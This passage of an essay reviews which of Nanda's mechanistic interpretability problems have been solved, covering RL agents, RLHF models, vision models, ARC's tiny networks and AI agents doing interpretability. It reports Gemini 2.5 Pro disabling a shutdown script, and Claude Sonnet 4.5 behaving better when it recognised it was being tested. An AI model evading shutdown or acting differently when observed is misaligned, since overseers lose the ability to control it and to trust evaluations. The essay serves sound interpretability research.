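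Sparse dictionaries have also superseded item 8.1, which was to break Leela's activations into parts with an older method, non-negative matrix factorisation. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a similar dictionary for two layers of another chess model, MAIA-3. Item 8.2, which was to do this kind of work on a program that plays Go, is partly solved. In 2023 Haoxing Du and co-workers found a small set of components in the Go program Leela Zero that are responsible for evaluating ladders, a common tactic.

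### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Items 8.5 to 8.7 are about goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and co-workers trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent often went to the corner anyway.

Ulisse Mini and co-workers examined this network in 2023. According to *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they inspected its channels by hand instead of training probes. They found eleven channels that track the cheese, and by editing them they could sometimes send the agent to a place they chose. The network had learned both "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner", and the layout of the maze affected which one it followed. Item 8.5 is only partly solved, because control over the agent was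 incomplete and the researchers understood the attraction to the cheese better than the rest of the decision.

Item 8.7 is to predict a similar failure in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training. Agents trained this way run to the end even when the coin is somewhere else. The earlier paper *Understanding RL Vision* shows that a CoinRun agent uses coins, enemies and obstacles to estimate its chance of success. But because the coin is always at the end during training, this finding doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Item 8.7 remains unanswered, as does item 8.6, which concerns the same problem in two smaller grid worlds.

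### Questions that outlived CarperAI's model

Items 8.11 to 8.13 are about a language model that the research group CarperAI planned to train with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. CarperAI's model never became a standard subject for interpretability research, but researchers could soon study the same questions in other models.

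**How does such a model differ from an ordinary one (8.11)?** In 2024 Andrew Lee and co-workers trained GPT-2 Medium to avoid toxic text, using a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The trained model still had the components that promote toxic words, but it had learned small changes that avoided activating them. The researchers could reverse the effect. The same year, Andy Arditi and co-workers found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) addresses the general question using a sparse autoencoder. Problem 8.11 is partly solved. Problem 8.14, on training and interpreting a small model of this kind, is also partly solved, and the GPT-2 experiment is the closest match.

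**Does it contain circuits for longer-term planning (8.12)?** Lindsey and colleagues found a planning circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model activated features for possible final words, such as "rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a line with a different ending. This partly solves the problem, but the planning covers only one line of verse, and the researchers didn't test whether RLHF had produced the ability.

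**Can one interpret the reward model (8.13)?** Nanda suggested starting by entering text and looking at the scores. Brian Christian and co-workers did this systematically in 2025, scoring every possible one-token answer to questions such as what the best thing in the world is. The ten public reward models they tested differed considerably and tended to overvalue common words. The problem is partly solved, since these results show what the models reward but not how they compute it.

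Decision transformers, the subject of items 8.8 and 8.9, treat reinforcement learning as a prediction task. They take a desired reward and the history of a game as input and predict the next action. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph analysed a small decision transformer and built an app for exploring it, so both items are partly solved.

### Image models after the curve detectors

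By 2022 researchers had explained in detail how neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 detect curves, and had written weights for curve detectors by hand. Item 7.8 is to look more closely at the same network's polysemantic neurons. In 2024 Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and split some of these neurons into simpler features. She also found curve detectors for orientations that no individual neuron seemed to cover. The item is partly solved, because her work covers only early layers and doesn't explain why particular features share a neuron.

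Item 7.12 is about the attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In 2023, Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt used a method similar to direct logit attribution to split CLIP's final representation of an image into the contributions of individual heads. They then searched for the texts that best described each head's contribution. Some heads in the later layers specialised in colour, shape, counting or location.

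The descriptions of CLIP's attention heads were tested on photographs of birds. CLIP tends to mistake a land bird for a water bird if there is water behind it, and removing the heads associated with location made it more accurate on these photographs. This is good causal evidence about what the heads contribute, but it doesn't show what determines where they attend, and some heads had no clear role. Items 7.12 and 7.2, on applying these techniques to vision transformers generally, are partly solved.

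Item 7.13 is about generating text that strongly activates a chosen neuron, including in language models. Ben Thompson and co-workers partly solved it in 2024 by developing a method for language models.

For image generators, dictionaries have superseded the neuron-by-neuron search in item 7.16. Item 7.17, on neurons for artistic style, has a partial answer. Viacheslav Surkov and co-workers found in 2024 that one part of the generator SDXL Turbo mainly controls colour, lighting and style. Item 7.18, on whether different circuits are active at different levels of noise, is also partly solved. Berk Tinaz and co-workers found in 2025 that changing features early in the generation process alters an image's composition, while later changes affect its style and the latest affect only its texture, but they studied features, not circuits.

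### The items nobody seems to have taken up

| Verdict | Category 7 | Category 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | – | 8.4, 8.15 |
| Partly solved | 7.2, 7.8, 7.12, 7.13, 7.17, 7.18 | 8.2, 8.5, 8.8, 8.9, 8.11–8.14, 8.16, 8.21 |
| Superseded | 7.16 | 8.1 |
| Unanswered | 7.1, 7.3–7.7, 7.10, 7.11, 7.14, 7.15 | 8.3, 8.6, 8.7, 8.10, 8.17–8.20 |

The table leaves out the open-ended items 7.9 and 8.22. The unanswered image items include hand-coding curve detectors that also handle colour (7.4), testing the curve circuit with causal scrubbing (7.6), and checking whether curve detectors appear suddenly during training (7.14).

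In category 8, the volunteers who planned to reproduce a transformer that learns new games from examples (8.10) have not recorded a result. Nobody seems to have explained how small agents trained on standard control tasks or Atari games work internally (8.17 to 8.19). *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* (Redman, 2026) fits simple control models to agents on several standard benchmarks, but these models describe the agents' behaviour and not their circuits. Item 8.20 is to train a second network to copy an agent and check whether the copy is easier to understand. The Sokoban agent would now be a good subject, because researchers already know which mechanisms to look for in the copy.

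Item 8.6 may be the best place for a newcomer to start. Its two networks are tiny, and their designers know which wrong goal each agent learns. It should be easy to try reading and then editing individual channels, which worked on the maze and Sokoban agents.

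## What separated the items that closed quickly from the rest

Thirty-three of Nanda's items count as solved by the standard of passing a stated test, and good evidence for item 2.4, explaining how a model forms a three-letter acronym, brings the total to 34. In 2024 Jorge García-Carrasco and co-workers traced this ability in GPT-2 Small to eight attention heads and tested the circuit with ablations.

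These items required very different amounts of work:

| What the item required | Solved | Items |
|---|---|---|
| An example of something | 18 | 1.7, 3.27, 4.17, 4.20, 6.5–6.8, 8.4, 9.3, 9.6, 9.8, 9.9, 9.29, 9.34, 9.47, 9.49, 9.56 |
| The result of an experiment, or a working tool | 10 | 4.1, 4.4, 5.15, 5.18, 5.21, 6.13, 6.47, 6.54, 6.58, 8.15 |
| An explanation of how a model does a task | 6 | 2.2, 2.4, 3.3, 3.5, 3.8, 3.16 |

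Only six of the solved items are explanations, and these took the longest. By the end of 2023, researchers had found at least seven of the examples and finished at least three of the experiments and tools, but they had explained only one task, continuing a sequence (2.2). The evidence for 2.4, 3.5, 3.8 and 3.16 came in 2024, and the best evidence for 3.3 is from 2026.

Several things might explain why some items closed quickly: they had a natural stopping point, researchers wanted the result, the model was small, the correct answer was known, code was already available, and the work didn't depend on a particular unit of analysis, such as the neuron.

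### Stopping points and interest

An item such as 6.7, on how ablation can mislead, can be finished with one convincing example. Items that ask for an explanation have no clear point at which they are finished, and even the explanation of the IOI circuit is still incomplete.

A question with a clear end point can close almost immediately. One idea on Apollo Research's 2024 list was to check whether sparse autoencoders learn pairs of features that point in opposite directions. A reader who already had an autoencoder with 256,000 features, trained on GPT-4, answered in the comments. Only 286 of the features, about 0.1%, had another feature pointing in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine below −0.9). This settled the question for that autoencoder, though others might differ.

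A stopping point isn't enough if few people want the answer. Most items in category 9 require only finding a neuron of a particular kind, yet researchers have solved just nine of the category's 60 items that have a definite question. Few people need to know which neuron responds to LaTeX, for example. Researchers have solved all four items on techniques that mislead (6.5 to 6.8), because anyone who publishes a circuit has to know when patching or ablation might give the wrong answer.

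It is hard to test whether interest helped problems close quickly, because the usual evidence that researchers cared about a problem is that they worked on it. Nanda's stars, which mark the problems he was enthusiastic about, predate the results, but they were a poor guide to which algorithmic problems would be solved. He starred 3.8 and 3.27 but not 3.3, 3.5 or 3.16, though all five were solved. He also starred sorting lists of varying length (3.2), which nobody seems to have explained.

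Two of the five solved algorithmic items were by-products of other projects. An item can be solved without being exciting in itself if it is the simplest place to study something else. Gross and his co-authors used the maximum of a list (3.5) because they needed a simple task on which to try out their proofs. Singh and co-workers answered 3.16 while investigating why induction heads form suddenly.

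### Small models and known answers

The two addition problems are the best matched pair on the list. Researchers have solved the one on toy transformers (3.8) but only partly solved the one on pretrained language models (2.37). The correct sums are the same in both cases, so having them can't explain why only one was fully solved.

A toy model that writes one digit at a time has to work out the carries, so Quirke and his co-authors knew what to look for and alter. Nobody knows in advance whether pretrained models compute carries, and researchers still have competing accounts of how they add.

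Knowing a task's intermediate steps seems to matter more than knowing its answer. A researcher can calculate every carry in a sum, the state of every square on an Othello board, and where a Sokoban agent will push each box, then look for these values in the network and alter them. Factual recall (2.7) also has known answers but no obvious intermediate steps, and researchers still can't explain how a model looks up the fact.

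Four of the six explanations are for toy models, so small size helps, but it doesn't guarantee success. The 14 items from 1.9 to 1.22 concern language models with one to four layers, and none has a known answer. These models learned from ordinary text, so researchers can't list in advance the steps they should find.

#### A network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo* in January 2026. This collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks, is a harder test of whether small size makes a network easier to understand. The networks ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

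For a list of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, this takes two neurons. ARC wrote a perfect version by hand, in which the neurons end up holding

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

If the list is (3, 5), the neurons hold 2 and 0. The output weights turn these into logits of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3. If the list is (5, 3), the neurons hold 0 and 2, and the network picks the second position. The trained network has ten parameters and does nearly the same thing. From the weights alone, ARC calculated that the trained network should fail on about one list in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

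ARC also more or less understands a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers. It does not fully understand a 432-parameter network that has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers. Five of the neurons form a fairly separate circuit that computes quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest with one position left out. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match them to the parts of a solution it had written by hand.

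This network is tiny, its task is easy to check, and ARC has published the weights and code. Explaining it is hard partly because ARC wants a method that estimates the network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as running the network on random lists would with the same amount of computation. The true accuracy is 95.3%, so a sample of 10,000 lists would typically be off by only about 0.2 percentage points. Nanda's items have a more lenient standard, an explanation that survives ablation or patching, and the five neurons would be good progress towards a partial solution under that standard.

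### Ready code and the unit of analysis

Ready code alone explains little about which items closed quickly, because it makes a project easier but someone still has to want the result. Item 2.18 is to check whether the IOI circuit reappears in other copies of GPT-2 Small. It is only partly solved, even though Nanda gave it his easiest rating and the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* includes the advice that one can "near exactly copy Redwood's code for this". Item 3.23 is also only partly solved, though it would take only a small change to Nanda's modular addition experiment.

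An item's unit of analysis explains whether it was superseded better than it explains whether it was solved. Of the 30 superseded items, 29 concern neurons or SoLU, and the other (8.1) names a particular method for splitting up activations. No item in the algorithmic category was superseded.

Item 3.3 concerns a network that does modular addition, and item 1.1 concerns a single neuron in a one-layer language model. Each neuron in the addition network mostly follows one wave, so describing the network neuron by neuron works well. Neurons in the language model are mostly polysemantic, and researchers switched to learned features before anyone had fully described one of these neurons. The question of whether a Sokoban agent plans (8.15) remained relevant because it doesn't require a particular unit of analysis. One group answered it with probes and another by examining channels, and a dictionary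 of features would have been just as acceptable.

### Did Nanda's difficulty ratings predict progress?

The first 98 items in the spreadsheet, from 1.1 to 4.4, show a strong relationship between difficulty and recorded work:

| Rating | Items | With existing work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| B | 46 | 8 | 17% |
| C | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| D, or a range such as B–C | 21 | 1 | 5% |

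Two A items, 3.3 and 3.21, have entries that are hard to classify. Counting both would raise the A row to nine of 13.

Much of this pattern comes from the kind of problem. Nine of the 13 A items are algorithmic. Among algorithmic problems, four of the nine A items and five of the 11 B items have existing work, almost the same share. Only three of the 35 B items in other categories have any.

The difficulty ratings seem to have predicted which problems people would attempt and record better than which ones they would solve. Of the algorithmic problems with a verdict, researchers have solved two of the eight rated A, two of the nine rated B and one of the four rated C. These numbers are too small to show that difficulty made no difference.

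The ratings also influenced which problems people chose. In the *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability*, Jay Bailey said he wanted a single document that readers could sort by difficulty. Beginners who sorted it that way would have seen the A items first. If those items have more recorded work, it may be because they were easier, because more people tried them, or both.

Failed attempts are mostly unrecorded. Eight of the 98 items have a volunteer's name but no finished work, and there is no way to tell whether the problem was too hard or the volunteer got busy. Successful researchers don't always report back either. The entry for acronyms (2.4) still names only someone who took an interest in July 2023, although García-Carrasco and co-workers published their circuit in 2024. The missing failures also bias the verdicts, because a literature search is much more likely to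 find a published success than an abandoned project.

### What happened when AI agents tried

AI agents have recently attempted problems of this kind, which helps separate the difficulty of having an idea from that of testing it. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents circuits from 84 small transformers that do tasks such as counting and sorting. Each transformer implements a known program, so the researchers could check the agents' account of all 163 components.

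The best score was 79% for assigning each component one of five general roles and 83% for describing the whole task. Describing exactly what each component does was harder, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4, for example, designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error.

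The researchers also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without making it follow a set procedure. It intervened in the network in only 15 cases, relied on observation in 12, and in four inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. Its descriptions of the tasks were as accurate as those of the agent that had to run tests, but guessing a task correctly isn't evidence for a mechanism.

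Agents are harder to grade on circuits in real language models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that reanalysed six published circuits, including those for IOI and acronyms. It made about 14 tool calls for each component, and its explanations often matched those of the original researchers. But a system that was given the results of a fixed set of experiments did about as well. Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but in a broader test it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

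*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a modern version of the neuron searches in category 9. Agents had to find the best feature for a concept, such as Portuguese or job postings, in a dictionary of 131,072 features. They wrote test sentences, looked at which features responded and submitted one feature. The researchers then compared it with a feature chosen by experts, using texts the agents hadn't seen.

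The best agent scored 93 out of 100 at separating texts about a concept from similar texts, close to the experts' 99. When the researchers amplified the chosen features to make the model write about the concept, the best agent scored 31 and the experts scored 58. Finding a feature that responds to a concept was again easier than finding one that causes the expected behaviour.

Better tools alone may not close the remaining problems. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, current mechanistic tools, such as models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have not given interpretability agents clear gains. If agents make plausible explanations easy to produce, problems with a reliable causal test should close first, and the rest could collect many confident answers that nobody has checked.

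### Is a quick answer worth having?

A problem can close quickly because it is easy and unimportant. Nanda found algorithmic problems less exciting than some others but recommended them partly as practice, and they are still used that way. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* is a series of monthly challenges, each with a small trained network and a starter notebook. The easier version of *Max of List* (2026) is a one-layer transformer that finds the largest of several digits, which is nearly the same task as item 3.5. Solving it will teach someone a lot but probably won't add much to what the field knows.

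The addition pair also supports this objection, since knowing how a toy model carries digits didn't reveal how Llama adds. Modular addition provides better evidence against it. In his post on algorithmic problems, Nanda guessed that none of the wave-based Fourier analysis would apply to other problems. Researchers later found similar waves in a transformer that multiplies and in language models that add. The toy result didn't explain those models, but it gave researchers a specific hypothesis to test.

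Some quick results were valuable because other people could use them. Automatic circuit discovery (6.13) became the starting point for a series of faster methods, and examples of misleading patches changed how researchers interpret their experiments. Speed is therefore poor evidence of value in either direction, and whether anyone used the answer afterwards is better evidence.

### How later lists chose problems

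Apollo Research's list came out of planning by its interpretability team, which had finished several projects and had more new ideas than it could pursue. The team published the ideas with their proposers' names and without difficulty ratings. The ideas ranged from precise to vague, and not every team member considered every project a priority.

Much of Apollo's list concerned sparse autoencoders and related methods, so it carried the same risk as Nanda's questions about neurons. One idea with less of that risk was to take a small language model trained on children's stories, write ordinary code for every rule one can find in its weights, and compare the code's performance with the model's. This gives researchers a number to improve, whether the rules came from neurons, heads or features.

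In 2025, Lee Sharkey and many co-authors, including Nanda, published a review with the same title as the Coda tracker, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They organised it by the field's goals and the steps in its methods, such as dividing a network into parts, describing the parts and checking the descriptions. They treated how to choose the parts as an open problem, which makes the review less likely to go out of date when researchers change methods. However, problems as broad as this one have no obvious stopping point, so nobody could keep a useful tally of how many have been solved.

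Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved furthest from the 2022 list. In December 2025 it announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choosing a measurable "proxy task" on today's models that would show progress towards that goal.

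The post's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They could tell that the 0% was misleading without having a complete explanation of the model.

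The team drew a similar lesson from its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reconstruct activations, without knowing how much accuracy would be useful. It learned more from its disappointing tests of feature-based probes.

Many of Nanda's 2022 items would not easily meet these criteria. The team holds projects on toy models and GPT-2 Small to a higher standard because those models' quirks may not carry over to frontier models. It also recommends a time limit for open-ended exploration and aims to find out within two weeks whether an approach is promising.

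In the comments, one critic objected that the most important discoveries are often impossible to justify in advance by their uses, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. The team accepts that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and thinks some researchers should do it, but claims that too many already do. The history of Nanda's list can't settle this disagreement, because most of the items were too small to produce a breakthrough either way, but it does support the more modest advice to decide early what would count as progress.

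### Checks for choosing or writing a problem

1. **Write down what would finish the project and what would prove the explanation wrong.** "Explore double descent" fails this check. "Does the model close a long nested list with too few brackets, as the proposed circuit predicts?" passes.
2. **Check that running the model isn't enough.** *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* recommends problems that are not just about a network's inputs and outputs. If a few prompts would settle the question, there is no need to open up the network.
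3. **List the intermediate steps you could calculate independently.** Carries, board positions and planned moves give you something to find and alter. If there are none, expect to learn where the information goes before you learn how the model computes it.
4. **Leave the unit out of the question.** "How does the model track indentation?" will outlast "Which neuron tracks indentation?"
5. **Name someone who would use the answer, and what they would do with it.** The user might be another researcher who needs a test case. For a practice problem, it is enough that you will learn something.
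6. **Try the simplest method first, and set a date to stop.** When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the DeepMind team read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions. They made it clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, and it always complied. They never had to look at its activations.
7. **Search for the task by name before you start, and publish what happened even if you fail.** A short note on what you tried would tell the next person more than a name in the tracker.
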